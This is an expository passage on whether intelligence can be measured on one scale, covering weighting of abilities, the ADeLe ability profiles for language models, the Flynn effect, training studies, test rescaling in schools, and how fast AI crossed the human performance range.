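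Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they deny that a formula can turn it into one number. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula about as plausible will give it a very different score.

People who hold this view give vision as an example. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes complex processing, but it is unclear how much this should count compared with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out would ignore a large part of what most people's minds do. Testing only what humans care about doesn't settle the matter either, because such a test favours humans. It might include spelling, which apes are bad at, but would leave out detecting electric fields in water, which humans can't do.

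Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman abilities in some areas, subhuman ones in others, and occasional mistakes that few people would make. For example, a usually reliable image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think this mistake would show only a blind spot, like our own susceptibility to optical illusions, whereas on the linear model it would show that the classifier is nowhere near our level. By the same reasoning, a language model with a high score on an IQ test may lack other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

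The more strongly abilities correlate, the less the choice of weights matters. If a mind that was better than another at one thing was also better at everything else, all weights would rank minds in the same order. Human abilities tend to correlate, as the general factor reflects, but abilities may not correlate in other kinds of mind.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over AI systems as long as the two are built differently. This prediction doesn't follow from the argument about weights, because a mind could be better than us at every ability even if there were no correct way to add the abilities up.

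### Two minds and three abilities

Suppose that we can measure three abilities in equal units, and that minds A, B and C have the invented scores below.

| | Reasoning | Knowledge | Social understanding | Average, equal weights | Average, reasoning counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 |
| Mind B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Mind C | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

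With equal weights, B is more intelligent than A. If reasoning counts for half and the other two abilities for a quarter each, A is more intelligent than B. Both weightings are reasonable, since the first favours no ability and the second reflects the central place of reasoning in most definitions of intelligence.

Equal weights are not neutral, because the resulting ranking depends on how we divide up the abilities. If we split reasoning into logical and quantitative reasoning, and each mind scores the same on both as it did on reasoning, equal weights for the four abilities give A 6.75 and B 6.0. A is now ahead only because we divided reasoning in two.

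### Prior knowledge and practice

Comparing two minds on a single skill can also mislead. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a chess program. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that developers can raise a program's skill as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

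On this definition, a comparison has to specify the scope of the tasks, what each system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 100,000. The first seems to be the better learner, unless its designers built in a good strategy. If the task were learning a language instead, the second might need less practice.

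The first system needed a thousandth of the practice, but we can't call it a thousand times as intelligent without a way to weigh practice against built-in knowledge. Chollet bases his formal definition on the mathematics of program length, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference machine. His ARC puzzles avoid some of these difficulties by assuming only knowledge close to what humans are born with. He therefore says they measure a human-like form of intelligence, so they don't provide a scale for all possible minds.

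Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's average performance across a range of tasks, which avoids the assumption that a single hidden trait explains the performance. But the average depends on how likely each task is to come up, so choosing these probabilities amounts to weighting the tasks.

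They propose a second measure, which is higher when a model's successes are less spread out across levels of difficulty. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a smaller spread than one that solves everything up to difficulty 10, so their formula oddly makes the weaker model about 32 times as general.

### Superiority without a single number

One mind can be superior to another even if there is no correct way to total their abilities. Mind C in the table is ahead of A and B in all three abilities, so it comes first whatever positive weights we choose. This ranking is a partial order, because it places C above A and B but doesn't rank A against B. Nick Bostrom's well-known definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, similarly describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

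Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this kind of superiority in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superhuman AI would kill us all. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an answer published online with the book, accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. An AI could have limitations of its own and still be far ahead of us.

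This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that without a single scale, nothing could be much smarter than a human. The reply is strongest if the AI is ahead in every ability. If the AI is ahead in nearly every ability, the weight given to each one matters again, though usually not much. Suppose a machine is one point ahead of us in 99 abilities and one point behind in another. Our overall score would be higher only if that one ability counted for more than half of the total. If we were ten points ahead in it, a weight of just over 9% would be enough.

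A partial order doesn't show how far apart two minds are. With equal weights, C leads A by more than it leads B (3.3 points against 3.0), but when reasoning counts for half, C leads A by less (2.75 against 3.5).

If each ability has equal units, we can at least put limits on such comparisons. Suppose people are ahead of chimpanzees by 2, 3 and 2 points in three abilities, and a machine is ahead of people by 6, 3 and 4 points. The machine's lead is three times as large as ours in the first ability, the same size in the second and twice as large in the third. However we weight the abilities, its overall lead over us is between one and three times our lead over chimpanzees. But if we can only rank minds within each ability, we can't set these limits.

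Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between humans and chimpanzees "qualitative" and don't estimate its size. They mention that human intelligence put us on the moon, which shows how much the difference between the two species mattered, but a small difference in ability can have large effects.

### A profile of 18 scales

If no total is correct, we can report each ability separately. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models with 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring more ability.

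A rubric for each scale describes levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or above, with three sample questions per level. In one classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might require level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. They call the collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

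They then gave the questions to 15 language models, including OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. As in C-test ONE, a model's ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right, but here only questions that don't demand a higher level on any other scale count. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. This figure doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike the results of factor analysis, which have been inconsistent for AI. In their supplementary material, Zhou and colleagues cite one study of language models that found three factors and another that found a single general one.

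A profile of separate abilities can explain failures that their total would not predict. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5, but the system will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

Profiles also help explain why one small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and 13.3% on another, OlymMATH Hard. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2 or below in all three, while a typical OlymMATH Hard question requires around level 4 and sometimes 5.

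To test how well the levels predict success, the researchers trained a program for each model to estimate, from a question's demands, the model's chance of answering it correctly. They then paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and checked how often the program gave the correctly answered question the higher chance. Guessing would score 50%. The programs averaged 84% on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar kinds of question but worse on new tasks (79%), and its score dropped more sharply on new benchmarks.

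These results show that the profiles are useful, but not that there are exactly 18 abilities. In the preprint, six of the scales predicted success nearly as well as the full set. Some scales are also broad enough to raise the weighting problem again. The scale for knowledge of the social sciences, for instance, covers history, psychology and art, and one model may do better in history while another does better in psychology.

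### Whether the levels form ratio scales

Zhou and colleagues say they designed the levels as ratio scales, with a true zero at no demand, so that a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. But they acknowledge that the rubrics only put examples in order. They add that researchers often treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales, which may be convenient for statistics but doesn't make the steps between levels equal.

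The predictions don't show that the steps are equal either. The programs are random forests, which combine many decision trees built from tests such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. If we replaced levels 1 to 5 with 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the trees could test whether it is above 9 instead and make the same predictions.

Zhou and colleagues say that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success. This doesn't fit their curves, on which the log-odds fall by the same amount with each level. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 and its log-odds fall by 1 per level. The log-odds are then 2 at level 2, zero at level 4 and −4 at level 8, so doubling the level doesn't halve them. If it did, positive log-odds would shrink towards zero but never become negative, and the model would get at least half the questions right at every level, however hard.

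They also give a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 6. By this rule everyone succeeds at level 1, so we could just as well call that level zero. The two questions would then be at levels 2 and 5, and the harder one would demand two and a half times as much as the easier one instead of twice.

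Abilities above 5 are especially uncertain because ADeLe has very few good questions at level 5 or above. When the researchers fit a curve to a model's results, they add an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and give it half the total weight. This point could strongly affect the estimated abilities of the best models.

### Levels based on the world's population

Zhou and colleagues left it to later work to check their rule of thumb against human results. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a group that includes several of the same researchers, attempted this using school and reasoning tests that people had taken. They define a question's level as

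L = −log_B(p)

where p is the proportion of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is a base that can differ between scales. At level L, one person in B^L succeeds. Everyone succeeds at level 0, and with a base of 10, one person in 1,000 succeeds at level 3.

Romero and colleagues estimated each base from how quickly success rates fell as ADeLe's levels rose. If the original rule of thumb were right, every base would be 10. The last two columns here are calculated from their figures and a world population of 8.2 billion.

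| Scale | Base | People per success at level 3 | Level at which one living person succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long a question takes) | 32 | 33,000 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 4,900 | 8.1 |
| Original rule of thumb | 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 300 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 | 14.0 |

One step on the original volume scale reduces the success rate slightly more than two steps on the knowledge scale do. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was about 1, so questions at higher levels were hardly any harder for people. Multiple-choice questions may partly explain the low bases. A quarter of people would answer a four-option question correctly by guessing, so with a base of 10 its level can't exceed 0.6, even if nobody understands it.

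Language models also estimated the success rates for the world's population. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in one international survey could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers asked language models to estimate what percentage of all people could do so, taking account of age, schooling, illness and forgetting.

They tested this method by having the models use a subgroup's success rates to estimate those of everyone who took the test. The estimates were off by an average of only three to four percentage points for a set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 points for an international test of mathematics and science. On the international test, the estimates had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true success rates, lower than the correlation of about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates.

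Even with perfect data, these levels would measure how rare success is. If better schooling raised the success rate on a question from one person in 1,000 to one in ten, the question would fall from level 3 to level 1 on a base-10 scale, even though answering it would take the same reasoning.

The spacing of the levels is also a choice. IQ points and these levels both come from people's ranks but space those ranks differently. Suppose only people above a certain IQ can answer a question. With a base of 10, raising that cutoff from 115 to 130 raises the question's level by 0.84, while raising it from 145 to 160 raises the level by 1.63.

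Romero and colleagues compare their method to taking the average human foot as a unit of length and using it to measure other things. We can lay a foot-long ruler end to end to measure a building, but we have no comparable way to extend a scale of rarity past the rarest human success. If nobody can answer a question, p is zero and the formula gives an infinite level, so this scale, like Thurstone's, can't show how far the question is beyond human ability.

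We could try to avoid this by imagining a larger population. A question that one person in a trillion could answer would be at level 12 on a base-10 scale, even though probably nobody alive could answer it. But we can't observe that success rate, so we would have to extrapolate it from questions that people do answer, and the result would depend on the curve we assumed.

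## Whether higher test scores mean greater ability

Claims to have raised intelligence nearly always rest on higher test scores. Haier argued in 2014 that such evidence can't be fully convincing without a ratio scale of intelligence, which nobody has. He applied this argument to memory training, early childhood education and every other treatment tried so far, and urged researchers to show restraint in reporting changes in intelligence.

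Saying that ability has increased, or that people are "smarter than before", requires only that levels of ability can be ranked, as long as the test relates to ability in the same way on both occasions. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance.

Most of Haier's examples are about invariance or chance, not the missing zero. A student takes the SAT, an American university admissions test, while ill and scores higher after recovering. People who retake a test benefit from practice. People chosen for their low scores tend to do better the second time, because their first result was partly bad luck. A ratio scale would not fix these problems. Reaction times in milliseconds have a true zero, but illness would probably slow the student's reactions too. Haier contrasts test scores with body weight, where he thinks a change is unambiguous. But drinking a litre of water adds a kilogram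 to a person's weight without adding any fat.

He also calls IQ an interval scale but denies that a rise from 100 to 103 equals one from 133 to 136. The two rises are equal by definition on an interval scale, so he is describing an ordinal scale. This is a problem for comparing the sizes of the two gains, but not for claiming that each person gained.

The order of scores is sometimes not enough to compare group averages. As the example of the two school classes showed, squaring the scores can change which class has the higher average. If a later group scores higher than an earlier one at every percentile, its average is higher on any scale that keeps the order. But if scores rose at the lower percentiles and fell at the upper ones, whether the average rose or fell can depend on how the scores are spaced.

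### Gains across generations

The largest known rise in test scores is the Flynn effect, named after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand. In 1987 he published data from 14 nations whose average scores had risen by 5 to 25 IQ points in a generation. Ordinary IQ scores don't show such a rise because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they norm a test on a new sample, so Flynn compared later generations against the old norms.

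A later meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, covered almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Full-scale IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or 14 points in half a century. Scores for solving unfamiliar problems rose by 0.41 points a year, and scores for acquired knowledge rose by 0.21.

If these points were amounts of intelligence, most of our ancestors in 1900 would have been in or near the range of intellectual disability. Flynn estimates in *Beyond the Flynn Effect* that the average person then would have scored between 50 and 70 on current norms. His figures for American children, from successive versions of the children's Wechsler test, suggest what is wrong with this interpretation.

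| Subtest | What the child does | Gain, 1947–2002 (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Says what two things have in common | 24 |
| Coding | Matches symbols to a key at speed | 18 |
| Block Design | Copies patterns with blocks | 16 |
| Comprehension | Explains everyday rules and situations | 11 |
| Vocabulary | Defines words | 4 |
| Arithmetic | Solves spoken number problems | 2 |
| Information | Answers general-knowledge questions | 2 |

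Similarities, Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information are all good measures of g, the general factor. If a rise in g alone had added 24 points to Similarities, it would have added far more than 2 points to Information.

Researchers can turn this observation into a test of invariance. They assume that

subtest score = a + b × ability + other influences

Here b is how strongly the subtest score depends on the common ability, and a is the expected score when ability is at zero on its scale. Invariance requires a and b to be the same for both generations. The gain on each subtest must then equal its b times the gain in ability, so the same gain in ability must account for the gains on all the subtests.

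Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, tested five data sets for measurement invariance. Three were Dutch: an adult Wechsler test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude battery from 1984 to 1995 and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from earlier publications on the Flynn effect. Invariance failed between generations because, on some but not all subtests, people from different generations got different scores even when they were equal in the underlying ability. Part of the gain on those subtests must therefore come from something other than that ability.

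Ability may still have risen. *Using Score Equating And Measurement Invariance To Examine The Flynn Effect* put raw scores from three editions of the adult Wechsler test on a common scale. It found some evidence of a real increase, but concluded that many published gains rest on an unwarranted assumption that the scores are comparable. Beaujean (2014) accordingly treats a difference in average scores as only prima facie evidence until someone has examined the test itself.

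Invariance can fail on a test that seems to need no schooling, such as Raven's matrices, in which people complete a pattern of abstract shapes. Fox and Mitchum (2013) compared people born around 1940 with people born around 1990. The later group was better at spotting abstract relations between dissimilar shapes. But among people with the same total score, those born earlier had worked out more of the rules behind the puzzles, so the difference in scores between the groups exaggerated the difference in reasoning.

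#### Whether g rose

Flynn compares the uneven gains to the decathlon. Good sprinters tend to be good high jumpers, but if a generation became obsessed with the 100 metres, sprint times could improve without any improvement in the high jump. He thinks cognitive skills have changed in a similar way. A child a century ago, if asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have replied that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Children now say that both are mammals, because science has taught them to sort things into abstract classes. Flynn concludes in *Shattering Intelligence* that society can develop such skills one at a time, however strongly they correlate among people living at the same time.

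Linda Gottfredson, a professor of education, objected in a reply to that essay that correlations can't be inferred from changes in averages. If everyone gained ten pounds, height and weight would be as strongly correlated as before. She saw no evidence that g had risen, and expected that if it had, scores would have risen most on the tests that measure it best.

Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier checked this prediction in *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), which combined 11 comparisons covering 16,663 people. Scores tended to rise less on subtests that measure g better, with a correlation of −0.38.

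That is good evidence that a rise in g didn't cause the whole effect, but g may still have risen. Suppose g rises by 5 points, and scores on two subtests rise by 0.8 and 0.6 points for each point of g, so they gain 4 and 3 points. If better teaching of a particular skill adds another 10 points to the second subtest, it gains 13 points in total, more than the first, even though g rose and the first subtest is the better measure of it.

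In the same exchange, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer doubted that there was a fact to discover about whether g had risen. He saw g as a convenient axis, like a line of longitude, and thought researchers could just as well draw axes for abstract thinking and practical knowledge that fit the historical trends. If he is right, the only answer to whether g rose is a list of the skills that improved.

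Flynn attributes only a small share of the rise in scores to familiarity with tests, mostly before 1950. He points out that American scores were already rising in 1932, before testing was common, and kept rising at much the same rate after testing had become less popular. Taking an intelligence test a second time raises scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 IQ points, and coaching raises them by about half a standard deviation, or 8 points, according to figures that te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) cite. These gains should shrink with each exposure, but Dutch scores rose faster each decade from 1952 to 1982.

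Most likely, people improved a great deal at particular skills, especially classifying things and solving unfamiliar abstract problems, while their arithmetic and general knowledge hardly changed. These are real gains in ability if "ability" means skill at these tasks. General ability may also have risen, but nobody has measured any such rise separately.

#### Where scores have stopped rising

The trend has weakened, and in places it has reversed. Teasdale and Owen (2008) report that Danish conscripts' scores rose through the 1960s and 1970s, particularly among the lowest scorers, levelled off by the 1990s and then began to fall. Norwegian conscripts' scores levelled off at about the same time. According to Flynn, British children's scores on the Wechsler arithmetic subtest fell by the equivalent of 6 IQ points between 1990 and 2003. Scores on Raven's matrices in German-speaking samples were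 flat from 2001 to 2011 but were rising again by 2024, and these data did satisfy invariance.

A fall in scores needs the same checks as a rise. The Danish result was a total over four subtests (logical, verbal, numerical and spatial), and Teasdale and Owen noted that a flat total can hide opposite trends in the subtests. The total alone is not enough to conclude that young Danes became less intelligent, or that their parents had been more intelligent than their grandparents.

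### Memory training and schooling

Generations differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the cause of a difference in their test scores. Training studies avoid this problem because researchers decide who gets the training.

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practising a memory task improved people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Half of their 70 young adult participants did the training. Every few seconds a square appeared on a screen while a voice read out a letter, and participants indicated whether the square's position or the letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. The number of steps went up as they improved. They practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. Afterwards their scores on a test of abstract patterns had risen more than the untrained group's, and those who trained longest had gained most.

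The comparison group did no training, so people who had spent weeks on the task may simply have expected more of themselves or tried harder. One kind of test is also a narrow basis for a conclusion about intelligence, and Haier warns that scores from a single test are less reliable than those from a battery of tests.

Thomas Redick and colleagues dealt with both weaknesses in 2013. They randomly assigned people to 20 sessions of the same memory task, 20 sessions of a visual search task that also got harder as they improved, or no training. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, memory capacity, speed, knowledge and multitasking. Both trained groups became much better at the task they had practised, but neither improved on the other tests more than the untrained group did. With only two or three dozen people per group, the study can't rule out a small benefit, but it should have detected one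 as large as the 2008 result suggested.

The training improved a specific skill, but there is little sign that it improved anything more general. Researchers learned this by using a better control group and more tests. Both teams used scores without a true zero, but a ratio scale would not have helped them determine whether the first result came from reasoning or from effort.

Schooling has a stronger record. People who stay in education longer tend to score higher later in life than others who had the same childhood scores. In 2015, Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary investigated what had improved, using data on 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied tests at about 70.

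If education raises general intelligence (g), it should raise scores on all ten tests in proportion to how strongly each depends on g, whereas teaching particular skills should produce some other pattern. The researchers fitted statistical models of each possibility and of a mixture of the two, controlling for test scores at age 11. The model in which education affected particular skills directly, rather than through g, fitted best.

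These Scots or their families chose how long they stayed at school, and a single test at 11 can't capture everything that influenced the choice. The result also depends on the assumption that g is a common cause of test scores. But it is hard to attribute the benefit to familiarity with tests, because people took the later ones half a century after leaving school. Education seems to have made them better at some kinds of thinking. That can be called being "more intelligent", as long as the phrase doesn't imply that every mental ability rose together.

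### Equal gains in score, unequal gains in ability

All these disputes concern whether scores have risen by more than ability. A small gain in score may also represent a large gain in ability, and equal gains in score may represent unequal gains in ability.

If one pupil improves from 100 to 110 on a test and another improves from 130 to 138, the first has gained more, by 10 points to 8. But if the scores are converted to a scale that starts at 1 for a score of 100 and doubles every ten points, the first pupil gains 1 and the second gains about 5.9, so the second has gained more.

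| | Before | After | Gain in points | Before, rescaled | After, rescaled | Gain, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pupil | 100 | 110 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second pupil | 130 | 138 | 8 | 8 | 13.9 | 5.9 |

Rescaling keeps the four results in the same order but makes the second pupil's gain almost six times the first's. If the second pupil had reached 140, the two gains would have been equal in the original points, but the second would have been eight times the first after rescaling. We can't tell from the ranks alone which scale is right.

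Some comparisons of gains hold on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. A pupil who goes from 100 to 110 has gained more than one who goes from 102 to 108 on any such scale, because the larger gain includes the whole of the smaller one. When people improve over different parts of the scale, however, which of them gained more can depend on the scale chosen. This problem is often severe near the top of a test, where few hard questions are left on which to show improvement, as with AI benchmarks that the best models have almost completed.

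#### How much would each pupil have to learn?

American school districts have judged teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise, which assumes that a one-point gain means the same for strong and weak pupils. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) examined this assumption for tests built on item response models.

Ballou describes two pupils who have different sets of seven mathematics questions and can each answer two. One pupil's questions need only simple addition, subtraction and chart reading, and counting on one's fingers would be enough. The other's need fractions, percentages, algebra and solid geometry. On the Rasch scale, both pupils need the same gain in ability to answer all seven, because the scale considers only the distance between a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty. Ballou asked 108 staff and graduate students at a school of education which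 pupil would have to learn more mathematics to do so. Only 15 said the amounts were equal, while 47 chose the pupil with the harder questions, 13 chose the other and 33 said there was no way to tell.

These answers don't refute the Rasch scale, since respondents may have been thinking of hours of study. That is a reasonable measure, though, and it would space the scores differently. Ballou suspects that item response scales compress differences at the upper end. On one reading test scaled this way, the average pupil gained 14.7 points between second and third grade (roughly ages seven to nine) and only 1.9 between eighth and ninth. Scores also varied slightly less among ninth-graders than among second-graders, though few teachers would believe that ninth-graders differ less in reading ability.

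To see how much this could matter, Ballou rescaled the mathematics results of 98,760 pupils in a southern state so that the median pupil gained about the same amount every year. The table shows the growth needed to stay at the 90th percentile from one grade to the next, as a multiple of the growth needed to stay at the 10th.

| Grades | Original scale | Stretched scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 3rd | 0.95 | 7.90 |
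| 3rd to 4th | 1.34 | 3.95 |
| 5th to 6th | 2.24 | 4.91 |
| 7th to 8th | 1.13 | 2.35 |

Over the next year, strong second-graders gained slightly less than weak ones on the original scale, but almost eight times as much on the stretched scale.

The 7.90 may be unreliable because Ballou fitted the stretch to the median pupil in each grade. The weakest second-graders fall below the lowest of those medians, where the curve is an extrapolation. This problem affects the other rows less, and their multiples are still two to three times as large as before.

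Ballou's remedy is to use only the order of scores and ignore the distances between them. His method compares each of a teacher's pupils with every pupil elsewhere in the district who had a similar score the year before, and counts how often the teacher's pupil scores higher. This method and a conventional one each placed 59 of 237 fifth-grade teachers in the top quarter, and 47 teachers were in both groups. If the top quarter earned a bonus, whether 24 of the teachers received it would depend on the method. The two methods also handle noisy scores differently, so units don't explain all of the disagreement.

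#### A gap that grows or shrinks with the scale

Rescaling can also change the direction of a trend. Studies of American schools often find that the gap in average reading scores between black and white children widens in the first years of school, which would suggest that schools make it worse. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) rescaled scores from two national surveys in ways that kept every child's rank. Plausible scales turned the widening into a narrowing in one survey and greatly reduced the widening in the other.

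If we use only the order of the scores, the data hardly limit how the gap could change over time. Bond and Lang write in a later paper that the possibilities range from a small gap that shrinks to one that doesn't exist at first and then grows. Nobody can tell from such data how schools affect the gap without first deciding how far apart the scores are.

### Anchoring scores to outcomes

Some economists propose using the outcomes that test scores lead to in order to decide how far apart the scores are. Flavio Cunha and James Heckman anchored children's test scores to adult outcomes such as earnings, which are measured in familiar units. On this scale, a gain from 100 to 110 counts as larger than one from 130 to 138 if it adds more to what people typically go on to earn.

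In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang instead replaced each score with the average amount of schooling that children with that score in that grade eventually completed. Before they corrected for measurement error, the gap still grew quickly, especially in reading. Chance affects test scores, so some children scored low because they had a bad day and later did well. This brings the predicted schooling of low and high scorers closer together and makes the gap look too small. After the correction, the gap was large from the start and roughly constant. A few measures of family background accounted for most of it in every grade.

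Anchoring gives a definite answer, but the unit now depends on the society. Imagine two countries where people with the same test scores earn different amounts:

| Test score | Typical earnings, country A | Typical earnings, country B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 110 | $36,000 | $40,000 |
| 130 | $60,000 | $55,000 |
| 138 | $69,000 | $58,000 |

The second pupil gains more in country A, $9,000 compared with $6,000, but the first pupil gains more in country B, $10,000 compared with $3,000. Measured this way, a pupil's gain in ability would change if the pupil emigrated, even without learning or forgetting anything. Everyone's gain would also change if their country's pay scales changed.

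Even within country A, the answer depends on whether we measure the gain in earnings as a percentage or in dollars. The first pupil's earnings rise by 20% and the second's by 15%, but the first gains fewer dollars. Economists have good reasons to use either measure, but those reasons are unrelated to how minds work.

Different outcomes can also give different spacings between scores, as the sociologist Meredith Phillips warned in a passage Ballou quotes. A scale that fits years of schooling may not fit earnings. A new test can't be anchored to adult outcomes until the children who took it grow up. Ballou also objects on moral grounds that schools owe pupils skills they can use as they choose, so it is wrong to value a child's progress by the income it will bring.

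These drawbacks may be acceptable to a policymaker who wants to know whether a reading programme is worth its cost, since raising future earnings is part of the programme's purpose. But anchoring doesn't measure how much more intelligent a child has become. It also works only over the range of scores for which there are outcomes. Earnings can give a size to the step from 130 to 138 because people at both levels have jobs, but there are no pay records for scores that nobody has reached.

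## What differences among people say about the room above them

The differences in intelligence among people offer one way to guess how much more intelligent than us a mind could be. The gap between an ordinary person and Einstein may be small compared with the gaps between species, though it seems large to us. Gene variants that people already carry might also combine to produce someone far more able than anyone alive.

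### The narrow picture and the wide one

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence spans a narrow range. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he describes a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, leaving the rest for greater minds. Distance along the line represents difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so Yudkowsky thinks only minor genetic differences separate them. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

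Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) lists other units on which the difference between an average person and Einstein looks trivial compared with the difference between mice and chimpanzees. These units include the number of neurons and the amount of evolution needed to produce the difference.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, came to the opposite view by comparing what people achieve. Its page *The range of human intelligence* cites William Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as those at the bottom, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum post, adds that in many fields the typical practitioner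 is closer to a complete beginner than to the best.

Each picture depends on its unit. A list of brain parts can't put Einstein close to the village idiot and far from a chimpanzee, because chimpanzees have the same three parts. Counting differences in DNA does give a distance. The physicist Stephen Hsu notes in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that two people differ at about one position in 1,000, and a person and a chimpanzee at about one in 100. By this count, two people are about a tenth as far apart as a person and a chimpanzee. But two people with the same IQ also differ at about one position in 1,000, so the count is a poor measure of ability.

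Output, by contrast, can make moderate differences in ability look enormous. Suppose that publishing a paper takes six skills, such as choosing a problem, solving it and writing up the result, and that one scientist is 50% better than another at each. If these advantages multiply, the first scientist publishes about 11 times as much (1.5⁶). Scores can also mislead, since a student who gets zero in the Putnam competition can still have mathematical ability. AI Impacts accepts that no good general measure exists for comparing different kinds of mind, and that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain some of the differences it lists.

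### How long programs took to cross the human range

Years of research may seem a more neutral unit. If the human range is narrow, programs should cross it quickly once they reach it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pages on Go, StarCraft (a video game) and ImageNet (a set of photographs to classify) give these estimates:

| Task | From first attempt to human beginner | From beginner to the top of the human range |
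|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (to 2017) |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | 21 years |
| Classifying photographs | Over 14 years | 3 years |

The games fit the wide picture and the photographs fit the narrow one, perhaps because "beginner" means something different in each case. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess has no experience of the game, but an "untrained" person looking at photographs has practised recognising objects all their life.

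Chess programs also kept improving after they passed the best people. By 2020 the strongest had an Elo rating of 3558, based on its results against other players. That was 676 points above the human record, or about a third of the gap between a beginner and the record-holder.

These historical crossing times come from programs built for one task, and general-purpose models have moved faster. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a 2026 post, placed groups of people on the same scale as AI models, using mainly technical and scientific tests. The trend line for the best models passed average people in December 2022, well-educated people from other fields in February 2024, and experts in May 2025. It was projected to reach top performers in October 2027, just under five years after passing average people.

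That scale puts the average person at 0.55, the expert at 2.54 and the top performer at 4.53, so the step from expert to top performer is as large as the step from average person to expert. This spacing could easily change, because most of the groups have only two to four results each. The researchers also left out eight tests that people find easy and models find hard. When they put these tests back, the average person ranked above the experts, because average people had mostly taken the easy tests.

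In August 2026 the same group replaced the single scale with four. Every model since 2023 was above all the human groups on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but the best models had probably only just passed the average person on abstract puzzles. So how long models take to cross the human range depends on the ability being measured.

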